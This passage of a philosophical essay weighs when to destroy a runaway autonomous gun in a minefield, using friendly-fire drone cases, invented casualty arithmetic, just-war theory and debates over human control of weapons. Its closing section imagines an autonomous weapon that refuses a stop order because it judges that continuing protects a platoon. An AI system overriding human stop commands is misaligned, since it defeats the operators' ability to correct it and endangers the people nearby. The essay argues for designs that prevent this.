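The pilot probably didn't know whose radar it was. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says the F-16 was looking for Iraqi air defences, and Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) reports that an anonymous defence official called the strike a mistake. The case is weak evidence of how people decide to destroy a machine they know belongs to their own side, but it does show how little time they may have. Commanders discussed the Reaper and picked a place to shoot it down, whereas the F-16 pilot decided alone, believing a missile might already be on its way.

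Nobody died, which was also partly luck. The official told reporters that the crew escaped injury because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. StrategyPage adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. Other reports of the incident don't confirm this. If it is true, the battery resembled the gun in the minefield more than any of the drones did, because it was armed and tracking a friendly aircraft with nobody at the controls. It still wasn't a runaway weapon, because its crew could get back to it.

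The pilot disabled the battery by hitting its radar, without destroying its launchers. The same approach might work on a gun that fires at movement, because it can't detect movement without a working sensor. But a HARM needs a radar signal to follow, and a gun that relies on cameras doesn't emit one. Somebody would have to aim at the camera, a small target, and the damage could make the gun fire blindly.

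### Why the gun is a different target

In some ways, the gun should be easier to destroy than these machines were. It doesn't move, so the people outside can find its exact position and take their time aiming. It won't fly on for several kilometres after a hit, and it isn't above a city. The crews at Palmdale failed because they were badly equipped and shooting at a moving aircraft. An army with a modern guided weapon should do much better against a small, stationary robot.

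The gun is harder to deal with in other ways. None of the four drones could fire at the people attacking it, but the gun fires at anything that moves, which might include a soldier getting into position with a rocket launcher. A drone has to come down when its fuel runs out, usually within hours, while a gun with a sleep mode can remain dangerous for a week. The wounded soldiers are also within the gun's range, and a weapon powerful enough to wreck a 167 kg robot could injure them with fragments or set off mines near them.

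The public record may also be misleading about how such attacks usually turn out. Thousands of people could see the shooting over Kyiv and Palmdale, and the S-70 fell in front of Ukrainian cameras. But the Air Force said only that a manned aircraft "took proactive measures to down" the Reaper, and the details emerged ten months later in leaked documents. If destroying stray drones is as routine as The War Zone suggests, many attacks may have caused no harm and gone unreported. Armies might equally have kept quiet about attacks that killed someone.

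### After the machine is down

Bringing down a machine can leave people on the ground with dangerous work. Chivers and colleagues report that drone crashes in Afghanistan forced American troops into risky missions to recover the wreckage before the Taliban could take the weapons. On 4 September 2009, nine days before the Air Force lost the Reaper, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile crashed about 70 miles from its intended airfield after a mechanical failure. Friendly ground forces destroyed the wreckage, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2010).

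After a gun is hit from a distance, the people outside also have to know whether it can still shoot. The Reaper lost its engine and still responded to its controllers when the link returned. A gun could likewise lose its tracks or its radio and still aim and fire. A camera drone might confirm that the gun is disabled by showing a shattered barrel. If the damage is less obvious, the rescuers must either assume the silent gun is disabled or send someone through the mines to check.

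## Destroying the machine or risking people

Armies buy robots partly to lose them instead of soldiers. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy's research office, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) call replacing people in "dull, dirty, and dangerous" jobs a primary reason for the military's interest in robots. Nobody owes anything to a 167 kg gun on tracks, and there is no reason to think it can suffer, so destroying it ought to be an easy decision if it endangers people.

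Often it is. The decision becomes hard when people's lives depend on whether the gun survives, or on how somebody destroys it.

### What counts against destroying the gun

The gun's price is the weakest reason to spare it. Money matters a little, because an army could spend it on protecting soldiers elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that every $10 million an army spends on armour and medical care saves one life. If two engineers each faced a 20% risk of death recovering the gun, the expected number of deaths would be 0.4, so the gun would have to be worth at least $4 million to justify sending them. Even then, the army would have to use the money it saved to protect lives.

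Secrecy is usually a reason to destroy the gun, as it seems to have been when Russia shot down its own S-70. But investigators can learn from an intact gun why it failed. If other guns share the flaw, that knowledge could save more lives than those of the two wounded soldiers. The army can get much of that benefit by switching the other guns off until it understands the fault, if it can do without them.

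The gun may also be protecting people. If 30 soldiers rely on it to cover one side of their position, destroying it could expose them to attack, and their lives count as much as the lives of the people it threatens.

In another version of the problem, the army is willing to lose the gun but can't destroy it without endangering the wounded soldiers nearby. The commander then has to weigh the soldiers' lives against those of the engineers who would go in. If the wounded were two farmers instead of two soldiers, many people would expect the engineers to accept more risk, although philosophers disagree about how much more.

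### The choice in numbers

The next example also uses invented numbers. If the people outside wait for the gun to run down, each of the two wounded soldiers has a 50% chance of dying. If they shell the gun, each wounded soldier has a 10% chance of dying from the blast or fragments. If they send two engineers through the mines, each engineer has a 20% chance of dying and each wounded soldier has a 10% chance, since the rescue takes time and may draw fire.

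Two changes make shelling less attractive. If the wounded lie right beside the gun, shelling has a 60% chance of killing each of them. If 30 soldiers rely on the gun for protection, losing it gives each a 2% risk of death, which adds 0.6 expected deaths.

| Option | Wounded well away from the gun | Wounded beside the gun | Wounded well away, 30 soldiers rely on the gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.0 | 1.0 | At least 1.0 |
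| Shell the gun | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Send two engineers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 if they return it to service, 1.2 if they can't |

When the wounded are well away from the gun and nobody relies on it, shelling is clearly best. It still results in 0.2 expected deaths, so the fourth premise holds, but there isn't much of a dilemma. When the wounded are beside the gun, shelling is worse than doing nothing, and the engineers are the best choice.

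The choice between shelling and engineers depends on three risks. Let *r* be the chance that shelling kills each wounded person, *e* the chance that each engineer dies, and *w* the chance that each wounded person dies during the rescue. With two engineers and two wounded, shelling costs 2*r* and the rescue costs 2*e* + 2*w*, so shelling is better when

*r* < *e* + *w*.

Here *e* + *w* is 30%, so a commander needs to know whether the wounded are close enough to the gun that shelling would have more than a 30% chance of killing each of them. This is hard to judge from the edge of a minefield.

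The case for sending engineers to save a gun that protects 30 soldiers is weaker than it may look from the table. The total for the rescue is 0.6 only if the engineers get the gun working again. If their chance of doing so is *q*, the total is 0.6 + 0.6(1 − *q*), which is below the 0.8 for shelling only when *q* is more than two-thirds. That is a high chance of success for two people repairing an unknown fault in a minefield, and their commander would then have to trust a gun that has just been shooting at its own side. If the army can cover the position some other way at little risk, the 0.6 for losing the gun's protection disappears and shelling is best again.

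A commander may also have better options than these three. Suppose the two wounded are beside the gun and each one's chance of dying rises by five percentage points for every hour without treatment. Spending an hour fetching a more accurate weapon adds about 0.1 expected deaths. If that weapon lowers the strike's chance of killing each of them from 60% to 20%, the total is about 0.5 expected deaths, slightly better than sending the engineers.

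The people outside could also drive a cheap robot back and forth until the gun runs out of ammunition, which would take at most ten minutes at one burst every 20 seconds. Stray rounds might hit the wounded, and somebody would have to count the bursts to know when the gun was empty. Even so, losing a cheap robot could avoid risking the engineers.

### What expected deaths leave out

The totals do not show who bears the risk. When the wounded are well away from the gun, each has a 10% chance of dying whether the commander shells it or sends engineers. Shelling spares the engineers without adding to the risk for the wounded, so it is the right choice on almost any ethical view. When the wounded are beside the gun, shelling spares the engineers 0.4 expected deaths but adds 1.0 among the wounded.

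Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, calls this kind of comparison a risk transfer ratio. He developed it for soldiers choosing between fighting at close range, which is more dangerous to them, and firing from a distance, which is more dangerous to civilians. Here the ratio is 1.0 to 0.4, or 2.5. Luban thinks it is wrong to put a large risk on other people to avoid a smaller one oneself, because this treats one's own life as more valuable than theirs. He doesn't expect soldiers to calculate such ratios in battle, where they may know only that something is "pretty risky".

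The totals also don't show how the risk is spread. If 30 soldiers each face an independent 2% risk of death, there is a 45% chance that at least one dies, but it is very unlikely that many do. If instead there is a 2% chance of a single enemy attack that would kill all 30, there is a 98% chance that nobody dies. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 in both cases, but a commander could reasonably worry more about losing the whole unit. A commander could also reasonably think it worse to order two people to take a 20% risk than to leave 30 people with the sort of risk they face most days.

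Consent also matters, because an engineer who volunteers has accepted the danger, while the wounded may be unable to say what they would choose. After Israel's 2008–2009 campaign in Gaza, a letter to The New York Review of Books pointed out that death is an occupational risk for professional soldiers but not for conscripts. On that view, an army of conscripts would find it harder to justify an order to enter the minefield.

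But consent alone can't settle the matter. *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* (McMahan, 2010) compares soldiers to police officers, firefighters and lifeguards, whose jobs give them a duty to take risks. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a rescuer who has two ways to stop a gang from beating a victim. The first is safe for the rescuer but injures the victim, though less than the gang would. The second leaves the victim unhurt but injures the rescuer, though less severely than the first would injure the victim. McMahan thinks a police officer should choose the second, while a passerby may choose the first. He adds that conscripts can have the same duty as volunteers if conscription is just.

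The comparison seems right for combat engineers, whose work includes clearing mines under fire. But a duty to take risks has limits. McMahan's officer accepts an injury smaller than the one the victim avoids, and it would be much harder to demand that each engineer accept a 90% risk of death.

### The duty to avoid unnecessary risk

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, offers a principle for deciding when a commander may order somebody into danger. He uses it to argue that armed forces have a duty to use drones. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes the argument, which has this structure:

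1. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The order must also not violate justice or make the world worse, and other things must be equal.
2. Unmanned aircraft protect their crews without making them less able to act justly.
3. Armed forces therefore have a duty to use unmanned aircraft for justified missions.

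Strawser calls the first premise the principle of unnecessary risk. It gives sensible results in the minefield case. If a decoy robot can empty the gun, the commander must not send engineers. If shelling the gun is just as safe for the wounded as a rescue, the commander should shell it. If the wounded are beside the gun and only engineers can save them, the principle allows the rescue.

But the first premise rules out only unnecessary risk and doesn't limit how much necessary risk a goal can justify. If the goal is to bring the gun back intact, sending engineers may be the only way, and the premise would not by itself forbid risking them to save an expensive machine. The commander still has to ask whether the goal is worth a life. Kasher and Yadlin (2016) set a stricter test in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*. They think a state may risk human life only when this is necessary to protect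 human life, and only as far as that purpose requires. An army that followed this rule would not risk engineers just because the gun is expensive.

Critics also object that willingness to take risks is part of being a soldier. In his influential *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must do more than avoid intending to harm civilians. They must also try to reduce the harm, "accepting costs" to themselves. He treats their acceptance of risk as the best evidence that they intend to reduce it.

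Olsthoorn replies that it would be odd to choose a manned aircraft over a drone if this put both the crew and civilians in more danger. A drone can fly lower and slower, which may give its operators a better view of who is on the ground. He thinks restraint in using violence defines soldiers more than acceptance of risk does. This seems right about the minefield, at least where a robot can do the job as well as an engineer, because sending the engineer would take more courage without making the wounded any safer.

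Strawser's second premise faces a different problem. Critics cited by Olsthoorn point out that armed forces also use drones where they would never have sent manned aircraft, and where the alternative is often to use no force at all. The hypothetical gun raises a similar issue. The army may have put it in the mined area to spare a human sentry from danger, as the principle recommends, but when the gun ran away, some of that danger passed to the two wounded soldiers and the engineers.

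Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the crucial moral question about killer robots is whether they can redistribute risk fairly. They believe some will, and defend the use of such weapons. A fair assessment of the gun would have to count the people it endangers when it fails as well as the sentry it replaces.

### When the people trapped are civilians

Suppose two wounded farmers are lying near the gun. The best-known dispute about how much risk soldiers must take for civilians began in 2005, when two Israelis, the philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin, proposed a doctrine for fighting terrorists who operate among civilians.

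In McMahan's account, Kasher and Yadlin start from the claim that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform" whose life is as precious as anyone else's, so a state needs a compelling reason to endanger it. A state must protect people under its effective control, whether or not they are citizens. Where it lacks that control, it isn't responsible for its enemies operating near bystanders. Kasher and Yadlin conclude that the state has no reason there to endanger its soldiers rather than the bystanders.

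Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit responded in 2009 with four versions of one story, which Luban retells. In each, Hezbollah captures a kibbutz, an Israeli communal settlement, and the army has to retake it. In the first three versions, the civilians inside are Israelis, American Jews who came to support Israel, or Americans who came to protest against its policies. In the fourth, the Israelis escaped before the attack, and Hezbollah brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields. Margalit and Walzer think the soldiers should take the same risks for all of them. Their guideline, which *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* quotes and criticises, is to fight "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants".

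In a letter to The New York Review of Books that June, Kasher and Yadlin called the kibbutz story a straw man. They argued that because a kibbutz is in Israel, everyone there is under Israel's effective control, and soldiers would have to protect all of them. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army with effective control of a place would not need to attack it. In a 2016 article, Kasher and Yadlin replied that control depends on the ability to impose one's will, even through battle. Luban thinks Margalit and Walzer had the stronger argument. The mined area shows how unclear the idea of control can be, since the army chose where to put the gun but can neither command it nor walk up to it.

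Kasher and Yadlin also deny that they put their own soldiers' safety above that of enemy civilians. They agree that an army must try to reduce harm to civilians, even at some disadvantage to itself, but they think it need not endanger its soldiers to do so. They point to Israel's use of leaflets and more than 150,000 calls to warn people in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer reply that some people never leave, because they are old or sick or have nowhere to go. This objection is especially strong in the minefield, where the farmers can't leave and the gun will shoot at them if a warning makes them try.

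McMahan rejects the main arguments on both sides. The equal worth of their lives gives soldiers no priority over civilians, and nobody had claimed that soldiers' lives are worth less. He compares the state, which has a duty to protect its soldiers, to a mother who sends her son on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. Her duty to him doesn't permit him to hurt them. He agrees with Margalit and Walzer that soldiers should bear the risk, but he thinks the reason is that protecting people is their job, rather than that they have the training and capacity to injure others.

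He also thinks it matters whether the civilians stand to gain. His example is a government that plans to kill 50 of 100 prisoners, chosen at random. A rescue that would kill five of the prisoners raises each one's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, so all of them have reason to want it. Choosing a rescue that killed five neutral bystanders instead would be unjust. Shelling the gun could be fair to the farmers if it improved their chances. It raises their chance of survival from 50% to 90% when they are well away from the gun, but lowers it to 40% when they are beside it, and in that case they have no reason to accept it. A family in a house near the minefield gains nothing in either case, so the commander should be more reluctant to endanger them.

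McMahan's prisoners, however, face a threat from their own government, while the farmers face a gun that belongs to the rescuers' army. Margalit and Walzer accept that a state may risk soldiers to rescue its own citizens, as Israel did in its 1976 raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda, without doing the same for foreigners. In their reply to Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they added that a state need not give foreigners everything it gives its citizens, such as health care. Their demand for equal care applies when soldiers themselves put civilians at risk. Luban makes the same distinction, and thinks anyone who creates violence has a duty to protect innocent people from it.

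If the gun belonged to the enemy, sending engineers in would be a rescue like Entebbe, and the army might reasonably do more for its own citizens. Since the army put the gun there, it owes foreign farmers the same minimum care as its own. This also weakens Kasher and Yadlin's argument here. They place responsibility in Gaza first on the terrorists who operate among civilians, but no enemy put the farmers beside the runaway gun, unless an enemy caused the fault.

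An engineer could still object that a programmer in another country made the mistake, so it is unfair to ask two people who had nothing to do with the software to risk their lives. This is a good reason to compensate the engineers and to hold somebody else responsible. But the farmers had even less to do with the gun, and they never took a job that involves such risks.

These views often lead to the same decision, but they differ when shelling would kill fewer people overall than a rescue but leave the farmers worse off. Suppose shelling has a 25% chance of killing each farmer and results in 0.5 expected deaths, while sending the engineers results in 0.6. Each farmer would face a 10% risk in a rescue, so shelling adds 0.3 expected deaths among the farmers and removes 0.4 among the engineers, a risk transfer ratio of 0.75.

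Someone who counts every life equally would shell the gun. Kasher and Yadlin probably would too if the army lacked effective control of the area. McMahan's argument from professional duty favours sending the engineers, although he allows that people who benefit from a rescue may have to bear some of its risks. Luban's rule about large and small risks doesn't settle the question, because the risk moved onto the farmers is the smaller one. But he thinks a soldier's honour may require taking risks for civilians, particularly when the soldiers' own violence endangers them.

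Luban asked officers who taught ethics at West Point about calling in heavy fire to protect troops. One major who had fought in Iraq answered that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable" than a civilian's. Luban received only four replies, all from career officers with philosophical training, so they show little about what most soldiers think. The major's standard would permit shelling the gun in this example. But the difference is only 0.1 expected deaths, and no commander could estimate the risks that precisely. In a case this close, it seems reasonable to favour the farmers, because they neither caused the danger nor agreed to face it.

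### Precautions when firing on the gun

International humanitarian law requires soldiers to do everything feasible to avoid unintended civilian casualties. Luban points out that it never defines "feasible" or specifies how much risk soldiers must accept. The law doesn't distinguish between civilians of different nationalities. It prohibits attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and protecting one's own troops can count towards that advantage. But Luban argues that it can't count without limit, because an army could then destroy anything it liked to keep its soldiers safe.

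These rules do not clearly apply to a strike on an army's own gun. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of them, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. A literal reading excludes strikes on friendly equipment. But the treaty requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally, and shells endanger the farmers in the same way whoever owns the target.

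The commander should first find out who is near the gun, perhaps with a camera drone flown high enough not to draw fire. The commander should then choose the weapon that will disable the gun with the least blast, and a firing position from which a miss will land away from people. Shells may also set off mines, so the commander should check an area wider than the blast. If the farmers are closer than the commander thought, he or she should stop the strike.

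Warnings need particular care. Walzer's best-known example of a good precaution is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who was ordered to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although this gave German soldiers a chance to come out shooting. In the minefield, the same warning could kill the farmers by making them move and set off mines. A better one would tell them to lie flat and keep still.

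The purpose of the strike also affects what the law permits. If the army is shelling the gun only to save the farmers, firing makes no sense when it is more likely to kill them than waiting. If the army wants to keep the gun's software from the enemy, it has a military advantage to weigh against the harm, and a lawyer might defend a strike that the farmers would have good reason to oppose. A commander should therefore decide what the strike is for before deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

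Luban describes the duty to take precautions as concerning civilians. If the people beside the gun are soldiers, their safety depends more on what their own army thinks it owes them.

### Reluctance to sacrifice a robot

A commander might also hesitate because people grow fond of robots. Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* reproduces an account of a test in which a many-legged robot cleared a minefield by setting off the mines. It lost a leg each time and kept going until it was dragging itself forward on its last one. The roboticist Mark Tilden was delighted that it worked exactly as he had hoped, but the army colonel in command ordered the test stopped because he considered it inhumane.

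This is one anecdote, but other people who work with robots report milder versions of the feeling. Mark Del Giorno, an engineer whose company built an unmanned vehicle for the US Army, said in Popular Science's *Robots Go to War* (2005) that "you start to associate personalities with each of them". He insisted that he didn't think of them as people, since a machine's "personality" might come from slightly loose steering. A Strange Horizons article about bomb-clearing robots notes that many observers have commented on troops' affection for them.

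None of this shows that a commander would let somebody die to save a robot. Nobody's life depended on the test the colonel stopped. Soldiers may also feel much less affection for a gun that has been shooting at them. Attachment is more likely to matter when they have to send a familiar bomb-disposal robot to draw the gun's fire. Even a short delay then could harm the wounded, who are still waiting for treatment. Crews could practise losing robots in training, so that they don't have to sacrifice one for the first time during a rescue.

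### Who should decide, and when

The people closest to the gun know the most about the situation but also have the strongest reasons to favour themselves or their friends. The engineers may prefer shelling, the wounded soldiers' unit may press for a rescue, and the officers responsible for the gun may want it back. Luban suggests that whoever writes the rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force, should decide how much risk those soldiers must take. That person works in calmer conditions and isn't choosing between their own life and someone else's.

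Kasher and Yadlin also conclude that somebody should set the rule in advance, although they disagree with Luban about how much risk is justified. They object to Walzer's formula, that soldiers should accept "some risk," because each soldier or commander could interpret it differently, which would make an operation hard to coordinate. They want a common rule that doesn't depend on commanders' personal values. Setting the rule in advance is probably good advice, since people who disagree this much about the ethics agree on it.

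Fairness is another reason to decide early. Before an operation, most soldiers don't know whether they will end up wounded beside a gun. A rule that keeps expected deaths low improves nearly everyone's chances, even though it will later go badly for some. McMahan similarly justifies risky strategies in war by asking whether the people they endanger stood to benefit when the strategies were adopted. The argument is weaker for the engineers, who know the army would send them, and weaker still for farmers, who had no say in the rule. The army can address the engineers' objection by capping the risk it may order them to take and asking for volunteers beyond that. For civilians, it can require more caution with shelling than minimizing total expected deaths would require.

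A headquarters can't know in advance how far the wounded will be from the gun, but it can set the rule and leave the commander on the spot to judge the facts. That commander should be able to order the gun's destruction without asking its owner, and the rule should state that the gun's price is no reason to delay.

The army can also make the choice easier before it switches the gun on. It can keep nearby a weapon accurate enough to destroy the gun without killing people beside it, and a cheap robot to draw the gun's fire. It can tell neighbouring units how much ammunition the gun carries, how long its battery lasts and when any timer will expire. It can also arrange another way to protect the soldiers who rely on the gun, so that nobody has to walk through the mines to repair it.

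## What the danger of runaway weapons proves about human control

Most of these preparations would be unnecessary if the gun couldn't fire without a person's approval. But requiring approval has drawbacks for an army, and the sixth premise is that they are worth accepting. Whether they are depends on what "human control" means. The phrase covers at least three arrangements, which differ greatly in their drawbacks and in how well they would have protected the two wounded soldiers.

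### Three meanings of human control

Two forms of human control are familiar. Semi-autonomous operation requires a person to approve each attack, and supervised operation lets a person intervene. People can also exercise control in advance by limiting when, where and what the weapon may attack, and then leaving it alone.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) makes a careful case that commanders can exercise control over a weapon in advance. The philosopher Kate Devitt compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders would study a weapon's behaviour in simulation, slowing down the fast decisions and speeding through the long quiet periods, until they understood it well enough to authorise what it may do later. They would make these decisions while they had time to think, and they would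 be accountable for the results.

| What people do | Gun in the minefield, link dead | Attack drone under jamming | Defence against a fast missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each attack | The gun should stop firing | The drone can finish an attack that somebody approved before the link failed | Often too slow |
| Watch and intervene | No help | No help | Can sometimes prevent a second mistake |
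| Set limits beforehand | Depends on the limit | Works if the drone keeps to its limits | Works if the system keeps to its limits |

The danger of runaway weapons is a better argument for requiring human approval than for relying on a supervisor with a stop button, which is how many people picture human control. The supervisor cannot stop a weapon once the communication link is lost.

Some limits set beforehand would have helped more than others. Less ammunition would have reduced the harm, but an instruction to attack only vehicles would have depended on the target filter, which may be the part that failed. Devitt acknowledges that a directive may not account for everything an AI system does, and she leaves open whether such systems can be predictable enough.

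The simplest way to limit the gun might have been to put it at the edge of the minefield, with a mechanical stop to keep the barrel from turning around. It could still have covered much of the same ground, and a soldier could have walked up behind it and cut the power. This setup needs no radio or software, but someone has to choose it before the gun fails.

### When an enemy jams the link

An army that insists on controlling its weapons by radio gives its enemy an easy way to disable them. The war in Ukraine shows how large this disadvantage can be. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimates in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times as likely to succeed. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes her as saying that it raises the success rate from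 10–20% to around 70–80%, which could be an even larger improvement. At the midpoints of those ranges, hitting ten targets takes about 67 drones without autonomous navigation and 13 with it.

However, most of these drones did not choose their own targets. Nover writes in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that when the report came out in March 2025, Bondar said "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes target lock, a common form of last-mile autonomy in which the operator marks a target before the signal disappears. Target lock is useful against jamming and also when a steep dive breaks a drone's satellite connection. Ukraine says that some of the drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, continued to their targets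 this way after losing contact.

Jamming therefore makes it impractical to keep a link open until impact, but it doesn't prevent an operator from approving each attack. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks needs approval only once, and the operator can give that approval while the link still works. A civilian may arrive in the final seconds, but a person has looked at the target and chosen it.

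The objection is stronger for drones that search for moving targets far behind the front. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, who said Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them. On this account, people choose the area but do not approve each target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator quoted by El HuffPost, says the Hornet uses target lock and that people remain substantially involved in every system now in the field. The drone may have more than one mode, or one of the men may be mistaken.

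If Brown is right, requiring approval would prevent Ukraine from making many of these strikes. But an expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200 km flight could make a drone searching on its own a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

This does little to justify the gun in the minefield, because a stationary gun can receive its approvals through a buried cable, which no jammer can block. Shellfire might cut the cable, but the gun would then stop, and the army could keep a radio link as a backup. The army would be less protected during the interruption, which matters if the enemy attacks at that moment, but it would lose much more by giving up most successful strikes by long-range drones.

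### When there is no time to ask

Missile defences face a harder problem. If a ship detects a missile 15 km away, approaching at 300 metres per second, the crew has 50 seconds to respond. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, writes in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that people who think for less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress doubt. By his own account, a person who had to approve the shot would probably make a poor decision or none.

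Sharkey does not object to these defences. He lists the Phalanx naval gun, Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and Germany's Mantis, which shoots down mortar shells. They defend a limited area and do not target people, and someone switches them on in an emergency. He therefore accepts control by limits set beforehand, at least for these weapons, but he admits that there is a fine line between them and fully autonomous weapons.

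The Patriot shootdowns show one problem with that line. Patriot is also a defensive system that does not target people, yet it killed three airmen. A rule that permits autonomous attacks on objects must account for the chance that someone is inside. That chance is close to zero for small drones, which carry nobody. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drone maker, is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that for now needs a person only at the final stage, according to *Украински AI*. Removing that person would be easier to defend than removing the person who approves attacks on soldiers, provided that falling debris doesn't endanger people below.

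The need for speed is also a poor reason to let the gun in the minefield fire without human approval. Somebody walking at 5 km an hour takes more than three and a half minutes to cover 300 metres, and anyone worried about mines will be slower, so an operator usually has time to look at the video and decide. The gun might lose to a soldier who fires at it from cover, because its operator needs a few seconds to respond. The army could often accept the loss of a robot, but this would be harder if the robot were protecting a platoon.

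A gun that requires approval to fire could call its operator when it detects someone, so nobody would have to watch a quiet minefield all night. Devitt describes a similar arrangement on the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat that sails itself for long periods and hands over to a remote operator when it needs one, for instance to avoid a collision. The gun's operator would have to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly, but would at least know that a decision was needed.

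Fast weapons can also make a mistake grow before anyone notices it. Sharkey gives a harmless example from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon kept responding to each other until a book about flies that normally sold for around $50 was priced at more than $23 million. He worries that two armies' weapons could escalate a false alarm in the same way. A commander who needs autonomy because the enemy's weapons are fast therefore has a reason to limit how far an automatic response can go.

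### Human soldiers also kill wrongly

Human control may not be justified if people do more harm than the machines would. Soldiers panic, take revenge and misread what they see. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could be fatal, whereas a robot has no life to protect and can wait for better information. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) reports that in 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin tried to design software that would make autonomous weapons act ethically more reliably than human combatants.

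Suppose Arkin's hope came true, and soldiers wrongly hit one person in every 100 engagements but autonomous guns only one in every 200. Over 10,000 engagements, soldiers would wrongly hit 100 people and the guns 50. One runaway gun, with the three expected casualties from the earlier example, would raise the guns' total only to 53, so the danger of a single runaway is not enough to answer Arkin. But if 20 guns shared a flaw and ran away together, their 60 expected casualties would raise the total to 110, more than the soldiers' 100.

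Critics of drones point out that an army may also use force more often when it risks none of its own people. If the number of engagements doubled, halving the error rate would leave the number of errors unchanged.

The comparison leaves out having a person check the gun's proposed targets, which could lead to fewer mistakes than using either alone. If the person rejects half of the gun's 50 mistakes, 25 remain. The person can't add new ones, because the gun fires only at targets it has proposed. Automation bias would make the person catch fewer mistakes, and the person would also reject some lawful attacks. Even so, Arkin's argument is much stronger against replacing machines with soldiers than against having people check the machines.

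There is little evidence so far for Arkin's hope. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* reports that drones that choose their own targets can hunt them more precisely than a human pilot can, and that opponents expect more mistakes and violations of the laws of war. It gives no error rates that would settle the dispute. Arkin certainly did not have in mind a gun that responds only to movement.

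A weapon that obeyed the law perfectly might also fall short of what people want from soldiers. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from Scharre's time with a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats walked around the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre and his colleagues did not shoot her, but a machine built to attack every lawful target might have. A programmer could forbid attacks on children, but only after thinking of the case.

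### Older weapons that nobody can recall

Devitt uses archery to show how gradually autonomy can enter a weapon. An expert archer judges the wind, waits for a lull and shoots, and cannot call the arrow back. If the arrow had stabilisers that corrected its flight, it would still carry out the archer's intention, though nobody would be steering it. Tomahawk cruise missiles and loitering munitions, which circle while they wait for a target, also follow a choice that a person made earlier. If commanders have long controlled such weapons by deciding when and where to launch them, it isn't obvious why they must approve every shot from a robot.

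The continuum is real, but differences along it can still be large. Devitt points out that control depends on how much time passes between a decision and its effects, and on what might change in that time. Suppose people wander into an area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that someone arrives is about one in 1,200 during a shell's 30-second flight, and 22% during the two and a half hours that a Harpy drone can search. During the week that the hypothetical gun can stay dormant, an arrival is practically certain.

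A commander who fires a shell can judge fairly well who will be there when it lands, but one who switches on an autonomous gun for a week can't judge who will be there when it fires, and relies on the gun to tell people apart. An army can limit how long a weapon may attack without a new human decision, just as governments set speed limits even though no particular speed separates safe driving from dangerous driving.

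Devitt's archer example also suggests that the commander's knowledge matters. A novice who shoots without checking the wind lacks control even over a simple arrow. A commander who doesn't know what makes the gun fire is in a similar position, even with a detailed list of permitted times and places.

### Machines that refuse orders

If a machine could judge an attack better than a frightened soldier, perhaps it should also refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must. This has some appeal in a case Devitt imagines, where a child walks into a building after someone has launched a missile at the building. She thinks it would seem just for the missile to abort or change course on its own, and the missile might be the only thing able to react in time.

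A machine able to refuse an order to attack might also refuse an order to stop. A gun programmed to protect a platoon could calculate that stopping would leave the platoon exposed, and keep firing. If that calculation relied on a corrupted target filter, an ordinary error would become a runaway because the gun could refuse the order to stop.

Designers can remove most of the conflict by treating orders to attack and orders to stop differently. The gun should fire only if the operator and the software both allow the attack, and it should stop if either does not. The software could then block an attack but never a stop command. This is another reason to send the stop command to a separate switch.

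This rule has drawbacks. An enemy could keep the gun from firing in a lawful attack by feeding its software false images of civilians. A stop command can also be wrong. An enemy might forge one to switch off a city's air defences, or a commander might order the defences to stand down so that a missile could hit a village. Encryption helps against forgery but not against a criminal commander. It still seems better to accept that rare danger than to build a weapon that can override any human command to stop.

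For a gun on the ground, "stop" means ceasing fire, but the term also needs a definition for weapons in flight, because a missile has to land somewhere.

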